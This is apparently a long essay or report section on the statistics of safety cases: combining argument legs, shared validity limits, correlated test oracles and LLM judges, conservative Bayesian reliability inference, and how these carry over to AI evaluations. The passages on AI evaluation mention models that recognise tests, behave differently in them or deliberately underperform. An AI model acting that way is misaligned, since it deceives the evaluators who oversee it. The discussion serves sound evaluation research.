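A developer can support one claim with several lines of evidence, each with its own assumptions, so that the claim may survive even if one line turns out to be worthless. Safety engineers call these lines argument legs. For example, hacking tests and a trial with human novices might both indicate that a model can't help a novice carry out an attack. Two lines can justify much more confidence than either one alone, but how much more depends on whether a single mistake could make both wrong.

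### Multiplying likelihood ratios

The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is its probability if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. In the invented example of 1,000 models, those unable to hack failed the hacking tests 95 per cent of the time and those able to hack failed 20 per cent of the time, so the likelihood ratio of a failed test is $0.95/0.2$, or 4.75.

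Bayes' rule is easiest to use here with odds, meaning the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. For two pieces of evidence,

$$\frac{P(C \mid E_1, E_2)}{P(\neg C \mid E_1, E_2)} = \frac{P(C)}{P(\neg C)} \times \frac{P(E_1 \mid C)}{P(E_1 \mid \neg C)} \times \frac{P(E_2 \mid C, E_1)}{P(E_2 \mid \neg C, E_1)}.$$

The odds start at $0.6/0.4$, or 1.5. One failed test raises them to 7.1, a probability of 88 per cent. If the two results are conditionally independent, both when the claim is true and when it is false, then $E_1$ drops out of the last factor and the assessor can multiply by 4.75 again, which raises the odds to 33.8 and the probability to 97 per cent. I. J. Good preferred the logarithm of the ratio, which Bloomfield and Rushby also use to judge how well evidence discriminates. With logarithms, the weights of conditionally independent items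 can be added.

Now suppose that weak elicitation hid the skill of some able models in the first test, and that 80 per cent of the able models that failed it also fail the second. The last factor is then $0.95/0.8$, about 1.2, so the second result raises the probability only from 88 to 89 per cent, even though it looks exactly like the first.

### Repeating a test that may be invalid

Shared assumptions also limit what any number of tests can establish. Suppose a system has a 70 per cent chance of being safe before testing, and the test method has a 95 per cent chance of being valid, whether or not the system is safe. A safe system always passes. An unsafe system passes a valid test 10 per cent of the time and an invalid test every time. The method is either valid for every test or invalid for every test, and repeated tests are otherwise independent.

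In 10,000 cases like this, the system is safe in 7,000 and passes every time. It is unsafe in the other 3,000, and the test is valid in 2,850 of these and invalid in 150. The first test catches 2,565 of the 2,850, which leaves 285. The second test leaves about 28 and the third about 3. But the system passes every test in the 150 cases where the test is invalid, so confidence in safety can't exceed $7{,}000/7{,}150$, or 97.9 per cent.

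| Tests passed | Confidence in safety if the test is assumed valid | Confidence in safety allowing for shared validity | Confidence that the test is valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 70% | 95% |
| 1 | 95.9% | 94.1% | 93.3% |
| 2 | 99.6% | 97.5% | 93.0% |
| 3 | 99.96% | 97.9% | 93.0% |
| 10 | 99.999999996% | 97.9% | 93.0% |

An assessor who took validity for granted would think that ten passes left a doubt of about 4 in 100 billion. The real doubt is 2.1 per cent, roughly 500 million times as large. In general, with prior confidence $p$ in safety and $v$ in validity, the ceiling is

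$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)(1-v)}.$$

Each pass is also weak evidence that the test is invalid, because an invalid test always gives a pass, while a valid one does so only 73 per cent of the time.

After the second or third pass, it is better to increase $v$, the confidence that the test is valid, than to add more passes. Raising $v$ from 95 to 99 per cent would raise the ceiling to 99.6 per cent. Evaluators could also run the test on a system known to be unsafe. In this example an invalid test passes every system, so a single failure would show that the test works, provided that it works on the real system for the same reasons.

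Another option is to use a second method whose validity is independent of the first's. If both methods have the same error rates, one pass on each gives 99.1 per cent confidence, compared with 97.5 per cent for two passes on the same method.

### When agreement is too good to be true

Confidence levels off in the example above, but it can also fall. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) describes a hypothetical clay pot that is equally likely to have come from Roman Britain or Italy. A laboratory test for a trace element is positive for 70 per cent of British pots and 30 per cent of Italian ones. But 1 per cent of pots come from makers who added the element during production, and these test positive 90 per cent of the time wherever they were made.

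The first few positive results make a British origin more likely. Confidence peaks at about 95 per cent after five and then declines, because contamination produces positive results more often (90 per cent) than a working test does on a British pot (70 per cent), so a long run of positives is more typical of a contaminated pot. The example's figures imply that confidence is down to about 62 per cent after twenty positives, and it eventually returns to 50 per cent. This decline could not happen in the previous example, because safe systems always passed and no fault could produce passes more often than that.

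Gunn and colleagues apply the same model to identity parades, using error rates from an experiment in which witnesses missed the real culprit 48 per cent of the time. If there is a 1 per cent chance that the parade is biased against the suspect, confidence in his guilt never reaches 95 per cent. It starts to fall after three witnesses have unanimously identified him, and with thirteen it is only about 52 per cent. Under ancient Jewish law, a defendant was acquitted if all the judges condemned him to death. The model gives that rule some statistical support, although judges who talk to one another don't vote independently.

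Their engineering example has a ceiling and no fall, like the safety example. Cryptographic software often checks that a number is prime by repeating a test that catches a non-prime at least three times in four. After $k$ rounds, the chance of accepting a non-prime should be at most $4^{-k}$, so 64 rounds would reach the usual target of $2^{-128}$. But a stray memory error could make the program accept everything. If $p_f$ is the probability of such an error, the chance of a false acceptance is

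$$4^{-k}(1 - p_f) + p_f.$$

Gunn and colleagues estimate $p_f$ at $2.6 \times 10^{-13}$ for a program that stays in memory for a month. That is more than $2^{80}$ times the target, and error-correcting memory can reduce it but further rounds can't. Their estimate assumes that at least one single-bit error would have this effect, which they show for a simple primality program but not for the one in question.

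Evaluators of AI models should be suspicious of some clean results for the same reason. Even a model that couldn't help a novice should solve a few easy puzzles, so if it solves none, the software running the test may be broken.

### Testing and verification together

In *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, Littlewood and Wright (2007) studied a safety case with two lines of evidence for the claim that a system fails less than once in 1,000 demands. One is a series of tests in which a test oracle found no failures. The other is formal verification, a mathematical check that the system meets its specification.

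They connected six uncertain quantities in a Bayesian belief network. Whether the specification is correct affects the system's true failure rate, the oracle and the outcome of verification. The test results depend on the failure rate and the oracle, and verification also depends on the failure rate. The sixth quantity is whether the assessor accepts the claim, which she does if testing and verification both succeed. Given the exact failure rate and whether the specification is correct, the results of testing and verification are independent. But nobody knows either, so a mistake in the specification can undermine both lines of evidence.

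Littlewood and Wright made two deliberately pessimistic assumptions, that a wrong oracle never reports a failure and that any system passes verification against a wrong specification. They kept the other probabilities as twelve adjustable numbers and solved the model algebraically, because they wanted to see what drives the results.

One important factor is whether the specification and the oracle are likely to be wrong together. In one calculation, the specification has an 80 per cent chance of being correct, verification against a correct specification makes no mistakes, and the system has passed both the verification and 4,602 tests. The remaining doubt is 0.022 per cent if the oracle is always right when the specification is wrong, but 9.8 per cent, more than 400 times as high, if the oracle is always wrong in that case.

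A second line of evidence may therefore add little. In another of their examples, the specification and the oracle are each 80 per cent likely to be correct, and there is a 10 per cent chance that both are wrong, compared with 4 per cent if they were independent. Verification alone leaves 12 per cent doubt, testing alone leaves 7.4 per cent, and both together leave 6.2 per cent.

### Does a second line cut the doubt to a third?

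Littlewood and Wright's best-known result is more encouraging. In what they call a reasonably plausible example, each line of evidence alone leaves about 12 per cent doubt, and the two together leave 4.5 per cent. They summarise this as cutting the doubt to one third, though the remaining doubt is slightly more than a third. Multiplying the two doubts would have given 1.4 per cent.

The example depends on an unusual assumption. Littlewood and Wright describe the correctness of the specification and of the oracle as positively associated, so that an error in one makes an error in the other more likely. But the probabilities they print make the association negative:

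| | Oracle correct | Oracle wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Specification correct | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Specification wrong | 0.25 | 0.10 |

The oracle is right 71 per cent of the time when the specification is wrong, but only 38 per cent when the specification is right. The published doubts follow from these figures, so the slip seems to be in the description. The slip matters because engineers usually derive the oracle from the specification, and Littlewood and Wright expect a positive association. With everything else the same, including the overall chance that each is correct, their formula gives a combined doubt of 6.9 per cent if the two are independent, and 9.1 per cent if the association is as strong as in the printed table but positive. In the positive case, the second line of evidence removes about a quarter of the doubt, compared with nearly two thirds in the printed table.

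### How good news can lower confidence

Littlewood and Wright also found cases in which two lines each raise confidence, but adding one to the other lowers it. In their main example, the system passes 10,006 tests without a failure and then passes verification:

| Evidence | Confidence in the claim | Probability that the specification is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.0% | 0.034% |
| Verification only | 96.6% | 3.9% |
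| Testing only | 99.96% | 0.042% |
| Both | 96.7% | 3.7% |

If an assessor has the test results and then learns that verification succeeded, their doubt should rise from 0.04 to 3.3 per cent.

This happens because almost no systems except perfect ones pass verification against a correct specification. The inputs imply that fewer than 1 per cent of systems would pass, whereas all of them pass against a wrong specification. A pass is therefore more than 100 times as likely if the specification is wrong. In that case the oracle is almost certainly wrong too, and 10,006 clean tests provide no evidence that the system is safe. Verification still helps on its own, because confidence starts at only 80 per cent and a pass rules out most of the bad systems. After successful testing, little doubt about the system remains, so the added doubt about the specification outweighs the gain from verification.

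Littlewood and Wright put more emphasis on the opposite direction. Clean tests raise the suspicion that the oracle is missing failures, which makes the specification more doubtful and verification worth less. This effect is small in their figures. Testing raises the probability of a wrong specification from 0.034 to 0.042 per cent, whereas verification raises it to nearly 4 per cent.

Favourable results from a single line of evidence can also lower confidence in a claim. In another of their examples, 17,921 tests without a failure lower confidence from 99.6 to 66.8 per cent, because the chance that the oracle (which judges whether each test passed) is wrong rises from 0.6 to 47 per cent.

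No one knows how often this happens in practice. Littlewood and Wright searched for such cases by computer, and they admit that some of the inputs look unlikely, such as near certainty that the specification is correct. They found no example in which adding clean tests to a successful verification lowered confidence, and they proved that this can't happen in their model when the claim is that the system never fails. They suspect that their pessimistic assumptions may contribute to the odd results, and they say their findings don't show whether experts judging real systems would hold beliefs that lead to such results. But they hadn't expected the results, so an assessor who adds a second line of evidence shouldn't rely on intuition about whether her confidence should rise or fall.

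### Is varied evidence always better?

Philosophers of science call the idea that varied evidence supports a hypothesis more strongly, other things being equal, the variety-of-evidence thesis. Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, showed that it can fail. In their model an instrument is either perfectly reliable, with probability $r$, or a randomiser that gives a positive report with probability $a$ regardless of the facts. They compare two positive reports from one instrument with one positive report from each of two independent instruments, when both reports concern the same prediction of the hypothesis. The single instrument gives more support when

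$$2(1-a)(1-r) > 1.$$

In one example, the hypothesis starts at even odds. Its prediction comes true 90 per cent of the time if the hypothesis is true and 10 per cent of the time if it is false, and $r$ and $a$ are both 0.2. Two positive reports from one instrument raise confidence to 80 per cent, but one from each of two instruments raises it only to 77 per cent. A randomiser that rarely gives positive reports is unlikely to give two in a row, so a repeated positive result suggests that the instrument is reliable, whereas a single report from each of two instruments tells the assessor less about either one.

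Bovens and Hartmann also show that a second positive report from the same instrument about a different prediction can reduce confidence in the hypothesis. Suppose the hypothesis starts at even odds, each prediction comes true 30 per cent of the time if the hypothesis is true and 5 per cent of the time if it is false, and $r$ and $a$ are both 0.5. One positive report raises confidence to 59 per cent, and the second lowers it to 57 per cent. Both predictions were unlikely to come true, so two positive reports suggest that the instrument is a randomiser.

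Later work disputes how far these results generalise. *The independence condition in the variety-of-evidence thesis* (2013) finds that the thesis does hold if unreliable sources are systematically biased instead of random, but that it needs qualifying if sources can be partly independent. *The variety of evidence thesis and its independence of degrees of independence* (Landes, 2020) argues that the 2013 measure of partial independence is inconsistent. *The variety-of-evidence thesis* (2017) finds that the thesis fails in even more cases, and that it can fail however reliable the sources probably are. *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* (2023) objects that an unreliable instrument gives no relevant information in the 2002 and 2013 models, and proposes a different account of error.

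If a faulty safety test passes everything, as in the shared-validity example, then $a$ is 1, the left side of the inequality is zero, and two independent methods always beat one. Many of the faults that worry AI evaluators also tend to produce passes, because weak elicitation, sandbagging and a scorer that rejects correct answers all make a dangerous model look incapable. Bovens and Hartmann's exception can arise only if a faulty test seldom produces reassuring results.

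### What if the lines turn out not to be independent?

In an example about unreachable code, Bloomfield and Rushby put confidence from testing at 95 per cent and from static analysis at 90 per cent. Multiplying the doubts, $0.05 \times 0.1 = 0.005$, gives a combined confidence of 99.5 per cent. They then multiply this by 90 per cent confidence in the sideclaim that the two lines of evidence are adequately diverse and independent, which gives 89.5 per cent.

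This is lower than the 95 per cent from testing alone. Bloomfield and Rushby comment that diversity adds little when confidence in the sideclaim is low, but by their calculation the second line of evidence lowers the score unless the assessor is more than about 95.5 per cent confident in the sideclaim. A developer could therefore raise its score by deleting good evidence.

The mistake is to treat the claim as false whenever the lines are not independent. If they overlap completely, static analysis adds nothing, but the assessor still has the evidence from testing, and Bloomfield and Rushby's own containment rule would give 95 per cent. Weighting both possibilities by the law of total probability gives

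$$0.9 \times 0.995 + 0.1 \times 0.95 = 0.9905,$$

or about 99.1 per cent. The second line cuts the doubt from 5 per cent to slightly under 1 per cent instead of doubling it.

The fallback of 95 per cent is fair if learning that the lines are dependent wouldn't reduce confidence in testing. But an assessor may discover the dependence by finding a fault that affects both lines, such as both teams having worked from the wrong version of the program. If such a fault lowered the fallback to 80 per cent, the result would be 97.6 per cent.

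Multiplying the doubts has another weakness, even when the lines are independent. If 95 and 90 per cent are the assessor's confidence after seeing each line alone, both figures already include her confidence before she saw either. If she started at 50 per cent, the likelihood ratios are 19 and 9, and the combined confidence is 99.4 per cent, close to Bloomfield and Rushby's figure. If she started at 80 per cent, the ratios are only 4.75 and 2.25, and the combined confidence is 97.7 per cent, which leaves more than four times the doubt that their rule gives.

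### AI evaluations with a shared scorer

AI developers often use language models to grade the output of other models, and may use several graders for safety. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested how much such a panel adds. The errors of its nine judges had an average pairwise correlation $\rho$ of 0.391. A standard formula converts this into an effective number of independent judges,

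$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho},$$

which for $k = 9$ is 2.18. As $k$ grows, the formula approaches $1/\rho$, so even an unlimited panel with the same correlation would be worth only about 2.6 independent judges. All nine judges were wrong on 5.1 per cent of the items, 51 in all, whereas independence would predict fewer than one.

The average correlation between judges' errors doesn't determine how often all the judges are wrong at once, which is the figure a safety case needs. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reports Chen's proof of this. Suppose there are three judges and four equally common kinds of item. All three judges are wrong on the first kind, and a different judge is wrong alone on each of the others. Each judge is then wrong half the time, any two are wrong together a quarter of the time, and all three are wrong together a quarter of the time. If instead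 a different pair of judges is wrong on each of three kinds and no judge is wrong on the fourth, the first two figures stay the same, but the three judges are never all wrong at once. Evaluators therefore need to count shared failures directly, on items whose correct answers they know.

Using graders from different companies may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture, which suggests that mixing suppliers is worthwhile. But it also found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, so the correlation may increase as models improve. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that graders from different providers were about as correlated as graders from the same one. It proposes giving less weight to agreement between graders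 that tend to make the same errors.

Different kinds of graders can make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with "decision models", another type of automated judge, and found that their errors were correlated. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors.

Some of this apparent dependence may come from errors in the answer key. If the key is wrong, every judge who answers correctly is marked as making the same error. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) raises this possibility in a study of rough numerical estimates, where thirty estimates from different models were worth only 1.65 independent ones. Shared training text and question wording would also produce this pattern, and the study doesn't separate these causes. Audits like OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench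 Verified can at least show how much of the disagreement with the key comes from faulty scoring.

### Shared elicitation and a shared model

Several test suites may also rely on one team's elicitation. In the example of 1,000 models, able models fail a well-run test 20 per cent of the time and a poorly elicited one 70 per cent of the time. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a team's elicitation was poor, and that a model fails five different sets of puzzles. If five teams did the elicitation independently, the chance that the model could help a novice would be 0.08 per cent. If one team did it for all five sets, the chance would be 1.5 per cent, about 17 times as high. Asking a second team to elicit the model on the old puzzles addresses this problem, which writing new puzzles doesn't.

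All tests of one model also have that model in common. If it recognises tests and behaves differently in them, or deliberately underperforms, it can do so in every suite, regardless of who wrote the puzzles or scored the answers. A safety case can therefore count five clean evaluations as five lines of evidence only if it includes evidence from outside those evaluations that the model did neither. That evidence could come from records of real use, as in Hsu and Arnesen's comparison, or from training a copy of the model to underperform and checking whether the evaluators notice.

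## What can testing without failures establish, and under what assumptions?

A system that has passed every test may still fail in use, because any finite set of tests can miss a rare failure. The number of tests determines how rare such a failure must be. Suppose the system fails with probability $p$ each time somebody uses it, and each test is an independent random sample of its use. It passes one test with probability $1-p$ and $n$ tests in a row with probability $(1-p)^n$. If $p$ is 0.001, it passes 1,000 tests 37 per cent of the time and 2,995 tests just under 5 per cent of the time. A statistician who sees 2,995 passes and no failures can therefore claim "at 95 per cent confidence" that $p$ is below 0.001. In general the claim needs

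$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

Salako and Zhao (2022) explain in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* that the classical claim of 95 per cent confidence means a system worse than the bound would have at most a 5 per cent chance of passing every test. This describes the testing procedure and leaves out what the assessor believed beforehand. Suppose that, of 1,000 systems that look alike to her, 900 fail on average 1.1 times in 1,000 uses and 100 fail 0.5 times. About 33 of the 900 worse systems and 22 of the 100 better ones would pass 2,995 tests. She should then be 40 per cent confident that a system that passes them all fails less than once in 1,000 uses.

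### Why testing alone can't show very low failure rates

Aviation rules require catastrophic failures to be so unlikely that nobody expects one "during the entire operational life of all airplanes of one type". Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, put that life at 100 million to a billion flights of about 90 minutes each, which implies a rate of about one failure per billion hours. Testing for a billion hours would take around 115,000 years, or more than a century with 1,000 copies running at once. Even if no failures occurred, the chance of another billion hours without failure would be only about 50 per cent.

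That 50 per cent follows from a uniform prior, which treats every value of $p$ between 0 and 1 as equally likely before testing. The average of $(1-p)^n$ over that range is $1/(n+1)$, so the chance of $m$ more successes after $n$ is

$$\frac{n+1}{n+m+1},$$

or just over one half when $m=n$. No engineer would start from a uniform prior, because it gives even odds that the system fails more than half the time. But an assessor who wants a better prediction has to say what she knows instead.

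Butler and Finelli argued in 1993 that tests can't establish the reliability of life-critical software. Littlewood and Strigini examined the same limits that year in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. The engineering standard IEC 61508 also recognises the difficulty, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, although it highly recommends probabilistic testing for software at its most demanding safety level.

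### Conservative Bayesian inference, step by step

Conservative Bayesian inference lets an assessor use prior confidence without describing all her beliefs about $p$. In the version in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* (Strigini and Povyakalo, 2013), she states only $t$, her probability that the system has no fault that could cause the failures she is worried about. A system without such a fault never fails in that way, however long people use it.

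With probability $1-t$ the system has a fault and fails with some unknown probability $q$ per use. She doesn't say which values of $q$ are likely. Strigini and Povyakalo proved that the most damaging way to spread the remaining probability is to put all of it on a single value of $q$, so it is enough to search for the worst one. After $n$ successes, the chance of $m$ more is at least

$$\min_{q}\; \frac{t+(1-t)(1-q)^{n+m}}{t+(1-t)(1-q)^{n}}.$$

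Take $t=0.9$, with 1,000 tests passed and 1,000 uses to come. Of 1,000 such systems, 900 have no fault and 100 do:

| Failure probability $q$ of the faulty systems | Faulty systems that pass 1,000 tests | Of these, still without failure after 1,000 uses | Chance that a tested system survives 1,000 uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 99.0 | 98.0 | 99.9% |
| 0.0001 | 90.5 | 81.9 | 99.1% |
| 0.00072 | 48.7 | 23.7 | 97.4% |
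| 0.003 | 5.0 | 0.2 | 99.5% |
| 0.01 | 0.004 | 0.000 | over 99.99% |

Suppose that a system has a prior probability $t$ of 90 per cent of having no faults, and that it passes 1,000 independent tests without failure. The chance of another 1,000 uses without failure under the same conditions is then at least 97.4 per cent, whatever the probability $q$ that a faulty system fails on each use. A uniform prior on the failure probability would give 50 per cent. The chance is lowest for an intermediate value of $q$, at which a faulty system would pass all the tests about half the time. Tests usually catch faults that cause more frequent failures, and faults that cause rarer ones seldom cause trouble later. When the number of further uses $m$ equals the number of tests $n$, the minimum is $2\sqrt{t}/(1+\sqrt{t})$, which does not depend on the number of tests.

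### How much of the result comes from the tests?

With $t=0.9$, the system had at least a 90 per cent chance of surviving any amount of use before anybody tested it. The tests added 7.4 percentage points. Other values of $t$ give very different guarantees:

| Prior | Future use a tenth of the testing | Equal to the testing | Ten times the testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| $t=0.1$ | 90.0% | 48.1% | 15.7% |
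| $t=0.5$ | 97.4% | 82.8% | 59.6% |
| $t=0.9$ | 99.6% | 97.4% | 92.7% |
| $t=0.99$ | 99.96% | 99.7% | 99.3% |
| Uniform prior | 90.9% | 50% | 9.1% |

If $t$ is zero, the guarantee is zero. Bloomfield and Rushby write in their 2022 report that the chance of survival is well above 90 per cent if $t$ exceeds 0.9 and testing covers more than a tenth of the total use. At exactly those values, the formula gives 92.9 per cent, which is only modestly above 90.

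So $t$ is an auxiliary assumption that needs support. Strigini and Povyakalo suggest two sources. The same organisation may have used the same process to build similar products that proved free of faults, or its verification methods may be known to catch a certain share of faults. In both cases, nobody knows for certain that a past product was free of faults, only that people scrutinised it and used it for a long time without trouble. Strigini and Povyakalo therefore also allow for "quasi-fault-freeness", where a system may have faults but almost never fails.

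A high $t$ may also not be enough by itself. Strigini and Povyakalo give the example of aircraft software that has a 90 per cent chance of being faultless, but would fail on 1 per cent of flights if it weren't. Few people would accept that, so a developer also needs evidence that failures would be rare if there were a fault. This second claim can be fairly modest. In the simplest calculation by Bloomfield and Rushby, 90 per cent confidence that a system has no fault, and a failure probability of 0.01 if it has one, give an overall failure probability of 0.001. Showing by testing that the failure probability is at most 0.01, with 95 per cent classical confidence, takes 299 tests without a failure, compared with 2,995 for 0.001.

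An assessor who guesses a pessimistic value of $q$ can end up with an optimistic answer. For example, if the assessor assumes that faulty systems always fail, a single pass proves that the system has no fault. The worst case also depends on the question. In the row of the table with $q=0.00072$, 900 of the 948.7 systems that pass (94.9 per cent) have no fault. That figure isn't guaranteed, because with a tiny $q$ it would be about 90 per cent. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) makes the same point for autonomous vehicles, where no single prior is the worst for every claim.

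### Early service as further testing

An aircraft type may enter service after only about 1,000 test flights, while the Airbus A320 series had made more than 150 million flights by 2019. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that on the first day regulators need assurance only for the first few months and the first few aircraft, not for the whole life of the type. If nothing goes wrong, those flights count as evidence for the next, larger stage, and so on.

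The staged approach limits the risk at each stage, but it doesn't raise the chance, as judged on the first day, that the aircraft type will finish its service without a catastrophic failure. With $t=0.9$ and 1,000 test flights, the guarantee for 150 million flights is still almost exactly 90 per cent. The approach also needs operators to report failures and regulators to act on them. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that the crashes of the Boeing 737 Max show it can't work without a genuine safety culture.

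A single failure reduces the simple guarantee to zero. It proves that there is a fault, and the assessor has said nothing about how often a faulty system fails. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, show that she can avoid this by also stating how likely $p$ is to fall within certain ranges. They calculate how many tests would justify a 99 per cent chance of 46 further successes:

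| What the assessor states | Tests needed with no failure | Tests needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| A complete uniform prior | 4,602 | 9,229 |
| Only its probabilities below $10^{-6}$, between $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-4}$, and above $10^{-4}$ | 46,861 | 52,320 |

Both rows are the same for the three ranges, so the large difference in the number of tests comes entirely from the shape of the prior within those ranges. An assessor can rarely justify choosing one shape over another.

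### When one test result depends on another

All these figures assume that the tests include each kind of use as often as it occurs in practice, that whoever judges the results recognises every failure, that the results are independent and that the system stays the same. If the judge might miss failures, or the tests might all share some other flaw, that doubt limits how much confidence any number of further tests can give.

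In practice, results are often not independent. A vehicle in sudden bad weather may make several mistakes in a row, and an error that corrupts a program's memory may cause others. Salako and Zhao model this with a second number, the probability that one failure follows another. They consider three assessors who are between 60 and 83 per cent confident that a system fails at most once in 10,000 demands. Regulators used this target for part of the protection system at the Sizewell B nuclear power station. Each assessor also assigns a 5 per cent chance to positive correlation between results and 5 per cent to negative correlation.

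As more tests pass, the conservative confidence estimate at first stays close to the estimate that assumes independence, but then it peaks and falls towards zero. Doubts about positive correlation cause the whole decline, while doubts about negative correlation make no visible difference.

A simplified example with invented figures shows why. Of 1,000 systems, 600 meet the target and fail independently once in 20,000 uses. Another 350 fail independently once in 2,000 uses. The last 50 also have a 1 in 2,000 chance of failing, but their results are tied together, so that they pass every test or none:

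| Tests passed | Good systems left | Bad systems with independent results left | Bad systems with tied results left | Confidence that the target is met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 | 350 | 50 | 60% |
| 1,000 | 571 | 212 | 50 | 69% |
| 10,000 | 364 | 2 | 50 | 87% |
| 50,000 | 49 | 0 | 50 | 50% |
| 100,000 | 4 | 0 | 50 | 7% |

As with the clay pots, a record this clean suggests that something is wrong with the testing. Salako and Zhao mention that the tests may be too easy or that the judge may miss failures.

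One failure could therefore increase confidence. If 50,000 tests contained exactly one isolated failure, confidence in this example would be almost 100 per cent instead of 50, because the systems with tied results can't produce that record. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) reports the same effect in some scenarios, but also finds that each additional failure usually means much more testing.

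Confidence declines this way only if no system is faultless. If 300 of the 600 good systems could never fail, confidence would level off at about 86 per cent. Preliminary results by Salako and Zhao suggest a similar effect, with the conservative figures moving much closer to those calculated under independence when there is a chance of no fault. Confidence after very long testing again depends on $t$.

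Records of past use can also cause problems. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor that decides when to interrupt a vehicle's planned manoeuvre. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by not intervening when it should. If the log doesn't record which type of failure occurred, an assessor may draw dangerously optimistic conclusions even when she tries to use the data cautiously. Assessors also need to reconstruct some outcomes, because a safe stop after the monitor brakes doesn't show that braking was necessary.

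### New conditions and new versions

When a developer changes a system, the old test results can still count in part as evidence about the new version. In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) propose that the assessor state how confident she is that the new system is no worse than the old one. A simple form of this argument uses the Fréchet bounds. If she is 95 per cent confident that the old version fails less than once in 1,000 uses, and 90 per cent confident that the new one is no worse, she can be at least 85 per cent confident that the new version meets the same limit.

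Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, apply the idea to an unchanged vehicle that moves from winter to summer driving. The assessor is 80 per cent confident, for each season, that the vehicle fails at most once in 10,000 scenarios, and 90 per cent confident that it fails no more often in summer than in winter. She wants to claim that it fails at most once in 1,000 summer scenarios. After 200 summer scenarios without failure, the published confidence in this claim is 84.4 per cent with no winter evidence and 89.9 per cent with 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios. They calculate that the 1,000 winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones.

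The guarantee is weaker than these figures indicate. Priors that meet every printed condition give 82.7 per cent with no winter evidence and 84.7 per cent with 1,000 winter scenarios, so the guaranteed gain from those scenarios is about 2 percentage points instead of 5.5. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave changes to the system itself for future work.

### What carries over to general-purpose AI models

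The arithmetic of passes and failures applies to AI models as it does to reactors, but a value for $t$ is much harder to support for AI models. Bloomfield and Rushby base justified confidence on "near-complete understanding" of how a system works, which developers don't have for a large language model. For a broad claim, such as that a model will never give harmful help, $t$ is close to zero and so is the guarantee. An engineer has a better chance of defending a useful $t$ for a small component with one function, such as the switch that cuts off a model's network access.

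Without $t$, the developer has only the number of tests. Even if Astra had completed all 54,000 tasks in OpenAI's simulation without a failure, and the tasks were independent, the 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate would be about one in 18,000. A service that handled a million such tasks a day could have 55 failures daily and still be within that limit.

Such a limit also applies only to the mix of requests in the test. A reactor's protection system faces a fairly stable range of demands, while people keep finding new uses for a general-purpose model, and some look for ways to make it fail. If a model gives dangerous help on one request in a million, 2,995 random tests have a 99.7 per cent chance of missing it. But an attacker who finds a request that works can reuse it and share it. Testing for misuse therefore has to combine random requests with deliberate attacks, and the strength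 of the evidence from failed attacks depends on how skilled the attackers were.

AI test results are often related as well. *AgentS4D* (2026), a benchmark of safety risks in AI agents, derives its cases from 76 source tasks. Because cases from the same task are dependent, it estimates uncertainty with a bootstrap that repeatedly redraws whole tasks to see how much the results vary. This is sensible when there are some failures. With no failures, every redrawn sample would also have none, and the uncertainty interval would wrongly shrink to zero. If an agent passed every case and the assessor counted each task as one test, the 76 passes would support only the claim that the failure rate is below 3.9 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

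Staged release transfers best to AI, because a developer can start with few users and limited permissions and expand both as it gains experience. But this approach assumes that the model stays the same between stages, and AI companies replace their models every few months. A claim that the new model is no worse needs separate evidence, as OpenAI found with GPT-6.1 Astra.

Two statistical methods from 2026 address repeated changes in systems that improve themselves. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* tests each proposed version with e-values. These measures of evidence average at most one if there is no real improvement, so large values rarely occur by chance. The method controls false acceptances even when someone decides to stop testing after looking at the results so far.

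*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) considers using the same benchmark to evaluate many successive versions of a system. Each reuse is another chance to accept a version that scored well by luck, so the method divides its allowance for error among the possible histories of accepted and rejected changes. It can then bound the total improvement by adding up cautious estimates of each accepted improvement, or by comparing the current version directly with the original. After several changes, the direct comparison can give a much tighter bound because it includes one margin for error instead of one per change.

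These methods limit mistakes about whether scores have improved. A model's average score can rise while it acquires a rare and dangerous failure, so a developer needs to count serious failures separately. That count restarts at zero for each new version unless someone can justify carrying over part of the old record.

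## Is a conclusion justified if every step came from a reliable method?

According to a leading theory in philosophy, whether a belief is justified depends on how often the method that formed it produces true beliefs. This is similar to judging a system by its test record. But reliability doesn't generally carry over from one step of an argument to the next, so a reviewer who has checked every method still needs to estimate the conclusion's probability before accepting it.

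### Process reliabilism

Process reliabilism, which Alvin Goldman set out in 1979, holds that a belief is justified if the process that formed it usually produces true beliefs. Goldman started from ordinary examples. People regard beliefs as justified when they come from seeing, remembering or careful reasoning, which usually lead to truths, and as unjustified when they come from wishful thinking, guesswork or hasty generalisation, which often lead to falsehoods. *Reliabilism and its Rivals* (Beddor 2026) points out that these examples don't establish reliabilism, because the reliable processes also tend to produce beliefs that fit the believer's evidence. Evidentialism, the main rival theory, holds that a belief is justified if it fits that evidence.

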